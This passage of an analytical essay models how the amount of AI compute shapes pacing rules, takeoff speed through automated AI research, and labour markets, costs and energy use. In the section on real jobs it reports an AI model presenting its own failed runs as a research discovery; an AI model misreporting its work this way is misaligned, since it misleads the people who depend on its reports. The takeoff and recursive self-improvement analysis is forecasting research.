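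Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They support the proposal anyway, because auditors would probably catch such crude tricks and companies could tighten the standard over time.

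None of these repairs would make the limit depend on how much AI is running. Two companies could have models at the permitted loss, with one using a thousand agents for its research and the other a million. Replacing perplexity with the ECI would not help, because both models would still have the same score. If running more agents can speed up research, the company with a million might be much closer to the next limit, and only a measure of quantity would show this in advance. Such a measure would also cover run-time scaling. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that governments have largely based their rules for frontier AI on the assumption that more capable models come from bigger pretraining runs, while companies are turning to longer reasoning instead.

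Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting a quantity, the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work toward the limit than let companies avoid it by relabeling research. The limit would allow safety research and giving outsiders access to models, so it would not restrict all deployed AI. But it would have to cover the agents that do a company's research, because they are both deployed AI and a means of building the next model.

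A compute limit's main weakness is that it restricts companies less as AI becomes more efficient. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimates, a company using the same amount of compute could do up to 13 times as much work of that quality after a year. Tenobrus of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers limiting perplexity to limiting compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Larsen and colleagues add that if a compute limit ended, a company could suddenly move its compute back to research, just as it could suddenly use better training methods discovered under a perplexity limit once that limit ended.

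The two kinds of limit therefore fail in different ways, and a regulator could use each to compensate for the other's weaknesses. A limit on capability would restrict what each agent can do, and a limit on research compute would restrict how many agents work on the next model. The regulator would have to lower the compute limit regularly as efficiency improved, which would require the measurements of tokens per task that forecasters lack.

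## What the quantity of AI implies for takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its speed depends partly on how much AI a company can run when its models first become able to do AI research. The chips are already installed by then, so the company could have a large research workforce within days by switching its model from other work to research.

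Chan and colleagues estimate that this AI workforce could be equivalent to millions of people, whereas leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. The AI workforce would look for better software, such as algorithms, training data and code. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, who then find further improvements. New chips take years to manufacture and install, but a company can use improved software almost immediately.

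Once AI is capable enough to start this loop, the size of the jump depends on how much AI is available. A company with ten times as many chips for running AI researchers starts with ten times the workforce.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small research project from April 2026 on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 agent-hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

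### Returns to research effort

The loop may speed up or fade, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model it with this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of software and E is the amount of research labour. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find as software improves. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but has a smaller effect if λ is lower, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

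Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Labour is then proportional to software, so E = kA, where k depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The number of chips affects growth through k. If λ is 1, doubling the chips immediately doubles the growth rate. The exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes after that, and Chan and colleagues summarise it with the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if it is 1 and slows if it is below 1.

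With the simple assumption that λ is 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−1/r). If r is 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so each doubling of software makes growth 1.26 times as fast and the next doubling takes 79% as long. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, from recent gains in training efficiency. Progress then looks like this:

| Doublings completed | Level of software | Length of the latest doubling | Total time | Pace compared with the start |
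|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 months | 10.9 months | 2 times |
| 6 | 64 | 1.4 months | 16.4 months | 4 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.6 months | 19.7 months | 10 times |

If r were 0.8 instead, each doubling would take 19% longer than the one before.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values at which progress would fade. Chan and colleagues use the averages of the central estimates to calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation.

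Those averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that λ is usually assumed to be at most 1. While r determines whether progress accelerates, the value of parallel work, λ, strongly affects how soon, because the exponent in the growth rate equals λ × (1 − 1/r). With the same r of about 1.39, the tenfold rise takes 17 months if λ is 1.40, 23 months if it is 1 and 44 months if it is 0.5.

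The projection also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the initial jump. Even with a λ of 0.5, a workforce 1,000 times as large would make progress 32 times as fast from the first day, if nothing else limited it. Omitting this jump makes the projection conservative, but the projection also omits limits on compute and data, which could matter more.

If A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of researchers who never get smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as roughly a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

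### How much research can run in parallel

Economists developed these equations for industries that grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues cite the economist Philip Trammell on why the equations may fail for very large workforces. Taken literally, they imply that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress in a finite time, but researchers have to solve some problems in order, and hardware speed is limited.

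Suppose a project consists of 30 one-day experiments, and the result of each determines which of two experiments comes next. Running them one at a time takes 30 days. A company with more chips could run both possible follow-ups alongside the first experiment, completing two steps a day by running three experiments. Completing three steps a day takes seven experiments, and completing ten takes 1,023. Each extra step per day roughly doubles the computing required, so a thousandfold increase in computing makes this project only ten times as fast.

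A researcher who can guess the right follow-up avoids most of that work, so greater capability can replace a lot of the quantity of AI here. Anthropic tested models on 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour. A separate Claude model judged that Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, suggested a better next step than the person 51% of the time, and that Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the test doesn't show that either model has better judgment than researchers in general.

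### Experiments need the same chips

Ideas for better software need testing, and a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, a company can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If σ is zero, a company with enough chips for 100 experiments a week gains nothing from researchers who can design 200.

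Whitfill and Wu's baseline model suggested that labour and compute replace each other easily. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ (the elasticity of substitution between the two) was about zero. Neither result is firm, because they had little data, particularly on wages and research compute. Which result is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a very large AI model. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small AI models in some cases, but some methods, including the transformer, bring large gains only at large scale.

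Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a formula between these extremes:

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same compute, making researchers 30 times as fast would make progress 6.5 times as fast. The exponents are rough guesses. If labour's exponent were 0.3, progress would be 2.8 times as fast, and if it were 0.7, 10.8 times as fast. Redwood Research warns that the formula may fail for increases of more than about 30-fold, and a jump from thousands of researchers to millions would be much larger than that.

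The estimates of r may also be too high. They come from years when computing power and the number of researchers grew together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. If the two grew exactly in step and labour's exponent is 0.55, the range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to between 0.66 and 1.05. Most of the new range is below 1, where software progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow over time.

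This correction would not be needed if better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs, because the number of experiments could then grow along with the number of researchers. But if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier training run, efficiency gains don't help, since companies also use them to train more powerful models. Which of these is true seems to me the most important unsettled question about the loop, and companies could answer it with internal tests.

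The need for experiments also reduces the initial workforce. Under Redwood Research's formula, a company makes the most progress by using 55% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 45% to run experiments. The workforce would therefore be 45% smaller than estimates that assume every available chip runs researchers. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as AI removes others. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, which may explain part of the rise.

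### Human tasks and slow training runs

Some research tasks may remain beyond AI for a while. If people have to do a share h of the work, and AI does the rest n times as fast as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / n)

If people still do 10% of the work, AI that does the rest 100 times as fast makes research 9.2 times as fast overall. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this only to 9.9. Cutting the human share to 5% instead raises it to 16.8. So once AI is plentiful, having it learn the remaining tasks speeds up research far more than running more copies.

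*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a growth model, in which better technology produces more research per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Chan and colleagues note that a fast enough automation trend could overcome the limit, but they found no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. High-level planning may be among them. In OpenAI's records, it was still a minimal fraction of the company's coding agents' output in August, although agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January.

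AI may also improve only some parts of the software. Suppose two necessary steps in training each use half the compute, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. Training then takes about half as much compute, but progress stalls until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a growth spurt. They expect such spurts because AI is probably better at work that a computer can check easily, such as speeding up existing code, than at designing new kinds of model.

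Training is also slow. A frontier run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten a run that has already begun. Ord shows that such delays change the mathematics of takeoff. In the example with r at 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 22 months. Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation time, meaning the time for one trip around the feedback loop, falls quickly towards zero. With any minimum generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

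The delay matters long before that date. If improvements arrive only every three months, and the pace at the start of each training run determines the size of the next improvement, software would be 16 times as good after 18 months as at the start. If improvement were continuous in the same model, software would be almost 190 times as good. Companies could shorten the delay by improving an AI model repeatedly after its main training run, but nobody knows how much it can be improved this way.

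### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of software > 1

The first quantity is close to r. The paper sets it to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Past models suggest that the last quantity is 6.5 when capability is measured in ECI points. The condition then holds if one more ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

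Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Even if that estimate was right and early 2025 models had no effect on productivity, productivity rose only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point was rising.

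This result depends heavily on r. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, slightly less than the observed gain. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would reduce the observed gain.

They also suggest estimating the gain in research productivity from one more ECI point as the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, times a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. For the gain to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half. The factor comes from an old study, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but forecasters can track the share. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, that one must have started at 1% or less.

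### Anthropic's code and METR's assessment

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would have bothered with before.

Redwood Research's formula offers a way to see how much the figure could mean for AI progress. It attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up directly:

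pace of AI progress = 2/3 × labour speed-up^0.55 + 1/3

An eightfold rise in code is compatible with quite modest acceleration of AI progress. Suppose coding and the rest of a researcher's work are equally important, so eight times as much code makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). AI progress would then be 1.5 times as fast. If half the code is unnecessary, the researcher would be only twice as productive and progress would be 1.3 times as fast.

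The poll result is disputed too. Redwood Research considered a true fourfold gain in labour very unlikely, but calculated that it would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Its best guess for Mythos Preview was a gain of about 1.55-fold, which would speed up progress by less than 20%. Anthropic also expected the true gain to be lower than its staff reported.

METR measured progress more directly. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate is that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The comparison period began in March 2024. Lorica reports that the estimate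 falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. By Redwood Research's formula, AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers almost four times as productive to have that effect. The staff reported a similar figure in March, although the models they used in the autumn were better.

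Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. Research compute differs from training compute because it also runs the experiments that test new ideas. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Suppose AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match. Research is then twice as fast, but AI alone would have made it only 1.46 times as fast.

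Tadepalli's distinction is the right one for takeoff, where the question is whether the acceleration can continue when the supply of chips can't keep up. If the question is instead what deserves credit for the acceleration, it is fair to say that AI caused the extra compute as well, since the company would not have wanted it otherwise.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's further conclusion that no observed bottleneck or strong diminishing return would prevent further acceleration. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all the work of building its successors, less than a year away. But a bottleneck that appears only when AI researchers greatly outnumber human ones would not show up in data from a company where progress has only doubled. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with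 clear answers, where Cunningham and colleagues would expect acceleration first.

The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

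### Compute that one company can redirect

OpenAI has published rare evidence of how quickly a company can move its chips between projects. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

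These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the compute, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A rule that restricts one dangerous model may therefore leave a company's research compute almost unchanged. The evidence covers only one week and only shifts of compute between research projects. It doesn't show that OpenAI could move chips from serving customers to research as easily, though the hardware would allow it.

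OpenAI used 44% of its compute for inference in 2025. If nearly all of that served customers, moving it to research would have given researchers about 1.8 times as much compute. Under Redwood Research's formula, research would also become about 1.8 times as fast if AI did all the work and the company increased the number of AI researchers and experiments in proportion. OpenAI would lose most of its revenue while still owing rent on its chips, so it probably could not continue for long without generous investors. A company that expected a decisive lead within a year might still think it worthwhile.

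World token volume would be a poor warning of takeoff, since it also rises when people make more videos. If a leading developer moved chips from serving customers to running experiments, its reported tokens would fall just as its research sped up. Totals also don't show how concentrated the chips are. Ten rival companies with a million chips each would repeat much of one another's secret research, while one company with all ten million could run a single programme. Even if research speed grew only with the square root of the number of chips (a λ of 0.5), that programme would progress about three times as fast as any of the ten.

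To forecast takeoff, a forecaster needs to track the compute that one developer uses for research, plus the compute it could quickly move there from other work. The forecaster would also need to know how the developer divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AIs that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run these AIs, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report all three kinds of spending.

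## What the quantity of AI implies for human labour

The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so a small share of the world's chips could multiply their work many times. The world's labour force is about 3.6 billion people. How many of them AI could replace depends on which tasks it can do and how much of each the available chips can handle.

### Which tasks, and how many AI workers on each

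Epoch AI put both factors into an economic model, which it described in *GATE* (2025). The model ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest for AI. The share that AI can do depends on C, the compute behind the most capable system, and begins to rise once C passes a threshold, C₀:

share of tasks automated = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

Here s is the share AI can do at the start, and C₁ is the compute at which it can do everything. C counts better algorithms as extra compute and includes an allowance for run-time scaling. If s is 10% and C₁ is a million times C₀, each tenfold increase in C adds 15 percentage points. Nobody has measured s directly, so Epoch AI chose the value that makes spending on computing the same share of world output in the model as in reality.

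The quantity of AI affects human labour through the number of digital workers on each task, which is the run-time compute used on the task divided by the compute needed to match one person. The compute needed rises exponentially with the task's difficulty. Suppose that matching one person takes 10^15 operations a second for data entry and 10^17 for tax planning. Hardware that performs 10^20 operations a second then provides 100,000 digital workers for data entry but only 1,000 for tax planning. A weaker model can sometimes do a hard task by reasoning for longer, but beyond a certain difficulty no amount of run-time compute is enough. A company with a fixed stock of chips must therefore choose between training, which widens the range of tasks its model can do, and running the model, which adds workers to the tasks it can already do.

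### When extra AI workers add little

The tasks in *GATE* are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the others. A small example shows how much this matters. An insurer has 100 employees, of whom 50 assess claims on paper and 50 inspect damaged homes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two tasks, the firm's output is:

output = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

A is the number of workers, human or digital, who assess claims, and B is the number who inspect homes. AI can assess claims but can't inspect homes. The table sets the firm's original output at 100.

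| AI workers assessing claims | Output if the assessors stay in their jobs | Output if the assessors become inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 191 | 364 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 396 |

Going from 1,000 AI workers to 10,000 raises output by only 4% in one case and 9% in the other. If AI could also inspect homes, the same 10,000 AI workers, split between the two tasks, would raise output to about 10,000. So a forecaster who knew only the number of AI workers could be wrong about output by a factor of 25 or more, and one who knew only which tasks AI could do would be just as unable to predict it.

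The last two columns show the two extremes that Epoch AI modelled, in which either nobody whose task AI takes over can move to another, or everyone can move at once. The two extremes differ even more in pay. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 AI workers and pays people what one more worker in the same role would add to output. If nobody can move, inspectors earn 3.6 times as much as before and assessors lose over 99% of their pay. If everyone becomes an inspector, they all earn 3.3 times as much as before.

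These gains last only as long as there is something AI can't do. Once it can also inspect homes, pay in the example falls back to its original level. It may fall further, because workers also need buildings, machines and land. If labour, capital and land have exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the production function, a hundredfold increase in labour cuts pay by 37% if capital also grows a hundredfold, and by 84% if it doesn't grow. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that the chance of such a crash within 20 years is one in three, though people could still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

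The model leaves out new kinds of work and does not distinguish manual tasks from mental ones. Both omissions probably make it overestimate how quickly AI will replace people. Manual tasks can require more than compute, as with a robot that inspects roofs.

### How capacity limits replacement

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI equals about 0.2% of the world's labour force. Epoch AI argued that this was too few to cause explosive economic growth, even if AI could fully substitute for people. The updated range of 14 to 23 million for spring 2026 is 0.4% to 0.6% of the labour force, and the price-based figure of 140 million is about 4%. These figures cover only OpenAI, but even several times its capacity would be small next to the whole labour force.

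The same AI capacity is much larger relative to a single occupation. The world has about 30 million software engineers, so 14 to 23 million digital workers could match roughly half to three-quarters of them on the tasks that AI can do. AI could therefore greatly change one large occupation while barely changing the economy as a whole.

The limit will loosen quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million agents on frontier models, and that these agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers. Even 100 million knowledge workers, at 40 hours each, would work 4 billion hours a week, while 33 million agents running without a break would work 5.5 billion. Delays in building data centres could push this back.

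Capacity mainly affects how soon AI could replace workers. If a new model could do all the work of 200 million clerks, but the chips available for this work could run only enough copies to do the work of 20 million, benchmarks would show full automation on the first day, yet employers could replace only a tenth of the clerks. If capacity then grew 4.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth for agents, they could replace 46% after one year and all of them after about 18 months. Models that needed less compute would shorten the wait, and competing uses for the same chips would lengthen it.

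### What an hour of AI work costs

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that having GPT-5 do an engineer's hour of debugging would cost $1 to $10, assuming a price of $10 per million output tokens. Since then, the best model has become more expensive, although the price of a given level of quality has fallen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Claude Fable 5.2's price as $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens.

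| Who does an hour of debugging | Cost |
|---|---|
| A software engineer | $50–100 |
| GPT-5 in 2025 | $1–10 |
| A model as good as GPT-5 in late 2026 | 5–50 cents |
| Fable 5.2, if it used as many output tokens as GPT-5 | $4–40 |

The third row assumes that the cost of debugging has fallen 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for certain benchmark results.

The most capable models can now cost about as much per hour as an office worker. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites tests in which the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That is about $35 per hour of running time, close to the minimum of $38 that OpenAI's spending figures implied for its own researchers' agents. At that price, an employer needs the agent to work much faster than a person or to do something the person can't.

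Wages and token prices don't settle the matter alone, because someone has to check the result and redo it if it is wrong. Letting AI try first saves money if:

cost of AI + cost of checking < chance of success × cost of a person doing the task

Suppose a task costs $75 when an engineer does it, and checking an AI's attempt takes 20 minutes and costs $25. If the AI succeeds half the time, an attempt is worth making only when it costs less than $12.50. At a 90% success rate, the limit rises to $42.50. Making a $10 attempt free would save $10 a task, but raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would save $30. For work like this, further price cuts now matter less than better reliability.

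### Where scarce compute goes

When chips are scarce, as they have been for the largest models, customers bid for them, and the chips go to those who get the most value from each hour of computing. Suppose an hour on one chip can do two hours of a lawyer's work at $150 an hour, or ten hours of customer support at $20. The law firm will pay up to $300 for the chip and the call centre up to $200. At any price in between, AI takes over legal work but not support, although it can do both.

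Bids for compute depend on how many hours of human work it replaces, as well as on the pay for that work. If the same hour of computing could translate what takes people 40 hours at $30 an hour, it would be worth $1,200, and translators would lose work before lawyers did. Well-paid tasks are automated first only when they take a similar amount of compute. Programming pays well and produces text that a computer can check, which helps explain why it accounts for so much of the demand.

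This sorting already affects who uses the best models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks can't justify paying for Fable 5.2. Their benchmark covers eleven fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. AI companies compete for chips in a similar way. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, summarises the argument that Anthropic and OpenAI will outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip.

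The scarcity of chips gives lower-paid occupations some protection, but mainly against the largest models. Mowshowitz thinks that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and a call centre may need only a small open model. Scarcity also stops protecting wages as chips become cheaper. If the computing that replaces a $20 hour of support costs $30, the employer saves nothing by replacing the worker. If it falls to $3, the employer has little reason to pay more than $3 for the same work, even if the chips have more valuable uses.

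### How well AI does real jobs

Hiring an AI worker makes sense only if its output is good enough to use, and tests on real work suggest that it often isn't. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would receive, and one attempt without help. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

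*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, completing an average of 65% of the required items, but all of their results would have needed revision or been unusable. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the tested models. Fable 5.1 studied many of Epoch AI's charts and still drew a cluttered one. Hong's November round added newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard.

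One task was dropped before the October results because AI had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to other tasks as models get full marks on them.

That could happen quite suddenly. Suppose a task has ten requirements, the client needs all ten, and AI meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, AI completes 1% of tasks. At 90% it completes 35%, and at 97% it completes 74%. Real requirements are not independent, but The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the same pattern. On 91 tasks from multi-week office projects, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

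The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to freelance work. It consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the following rates:

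| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index launched | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best rate rose sixfold in about eight months, though better scaffolding accounts for some of the gain. Anthropic has released two more versions of Fable since then, so the current rate is probably higher. At 15.8%, a client who sent every project to AI would still have to redo about five in six.

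GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of office work. Its public version has 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations, and graders compare AI's documents, spreadsheets and presentations with those of experienced professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gave GPT-5.4 the top score of 1,667 in March 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1,633. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a 34-point lead means graders would prefer GPT-5.4's work about 55% of the time. Because the ratings compare models with one another, a rising score does not show whether an employer would accept the work.

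GDPval tasks also come with the relevant files and a clear request. Epoch AI concluded in February that progress on such benchmarks will correlate with economic usefulness, but that the benchmarks' tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. Of these tests, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's own tasks better indicate whether AI can replace workers, because they count work as done only when a client or employer would accept it.

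### Employment and the volume of AI use

Better AI can leave employment higher or lower even in occupations where it does much of the work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sets out three possibilities: AI could hollow out jobs, gradually reshape them or create new ones, and it could do all three at once. Which of these dominates depends partly on how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper:

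hours of human work = amount of output × human hours per unit of output

Suppose a translation agency uses AI for 60% of the work on each document, so people spend 40% as long on it. If lower prices triple the number of documents, the agency needs 20% more hours from its translators. If the number rises by only 50%, it needs 40% fewer hours. A large increase in AI use can therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in the demand for human labour.

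Economists often study AI's effect on employment through exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. They compare employment in highly exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, before and after good models became available. Exposure describes capability, though, so it is the same for two call centres that do identical work even if one runs 50 agents and the other none. To separate the two, a researcher needs both measures for the same employers:

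change in employment = a × exposure + b × AI use per worker + c × exposure × AI use per worker + error

If c is negative, exposed jobs disappear faster where employers run more AI, and forecasts based on exposure alone will miss the differences between employers. If b and c are both about zero, counting tokens does not improve those forecasts.

The data for this exist, but different organisations hold them. Employers and payroll companies know who has a job, and AI providers know how many tokens each customer uses. Matching the two wouldn't by itself show whether AI use caused changes in employment. A firm that can't find enough staff may buy more AI, making AI appear to increase vacancies, while a firm in trouble may cut both staff and AI spending. Limits that providers impose for their own reasons, such as Google's cap on Meta, would give better evidence of AI's effect.

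A fall in hiring among young programmers, for example, is on its own weak evidence about the quantity of AI. Programming is both one of the occupations most exposed to AI and one of the heaviest users of tokens, so exposure and token volume would both predict the fall.

### Energy per hour of work saved

Useful work per token, the last factor in the amount of work AI does, is the hardest to measure and can change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a test of computer use, Astra succeeded at 72.6% of tasks in about 40 minutes each, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 65.7% in about 75 minutes each. Astra therefore finished about 1.1 tasks per agent-hour, about twice Sol's rate of 0.5.

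Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, measured useful work against electricity, whose unit does not change with the tokeniser or the price list. They ran five open-weight models on the 220 GDPval tasks and calculated:

net value per joule = (value of successful work − cost of running the AI) / energy used

time saved per joule = (expert's hours − AI's hours, on successful tasks) / energy used

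Work counted as successful if another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated it at least as good as an expert's. Successful work was valued at the expert's time multiplied by the median wage in that occupation. Failed attempts were valued at zero but still added to the total energy and cost. The AI judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, so its grading is fairly rough, which limits the reliability of the results.

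GLM 5.2 was the most productive model. On average across all tasks, weighted by each occupation's place in the US economy, it produced $74.19 of work per task and saved 1.64 hours. Its net value was $72.27 per task, which implies a computing cost of $1.92, or less than $1.20 for each hour saved. The model used 0.43 megajoules per task, about as much as a laptop uses in four hours.

Gemma 4 31B produced 44% less value per task than GLM 5.2 but used 77% less energy. With the energy GLM needs for one task, Gemma could attempt more than four and produce about 2.4 times as much value. Gemma, the smaller model, is the better choice when electricity is scarce and there is plenty of work, while GLM is better when the number of tasks is fixed.

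Accounting for energy also changes which work looks most worth automating. Engineering, such as computer-aided design, yielded about 10% more net value per task than software development, but software development yielded about 27% more per joule. Running one model on eight H100s instead of a single H100 cut the completion time by 22% but used 3.2 times the energy.

GLM 5.2 saved 65% less time per joule when compared with experts who used AI rather than experts who didn't. The experts with AI took about 23% less time, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often. Since many professionals already use AI, the lower figure is probably the better guide to what full automation would add.

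GLM 5.2 used about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity for every eight hours of expert time it saved. At that rate, an AI workforce doing the work of a billion people, each working 250 eight-hour days a year, would need roughly 150 terawatt-hours a year, or about 420 if the time saved is measured against experts who use AI. All the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025.

A forecaster can also start from prices:

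energy per workday = tokens × price per token × share of the price spent on electricity / price of electricity

If AI uses 10 million tokens to do one person's workday, at $1 per million tokens, the workday costs $10. If 6% of that pays for electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the workday takes 10 kilowatt-hours. Doing the work of a billion people would then take 2,500 terawatt-hours a year, five times as much as all data centres used in 2025.

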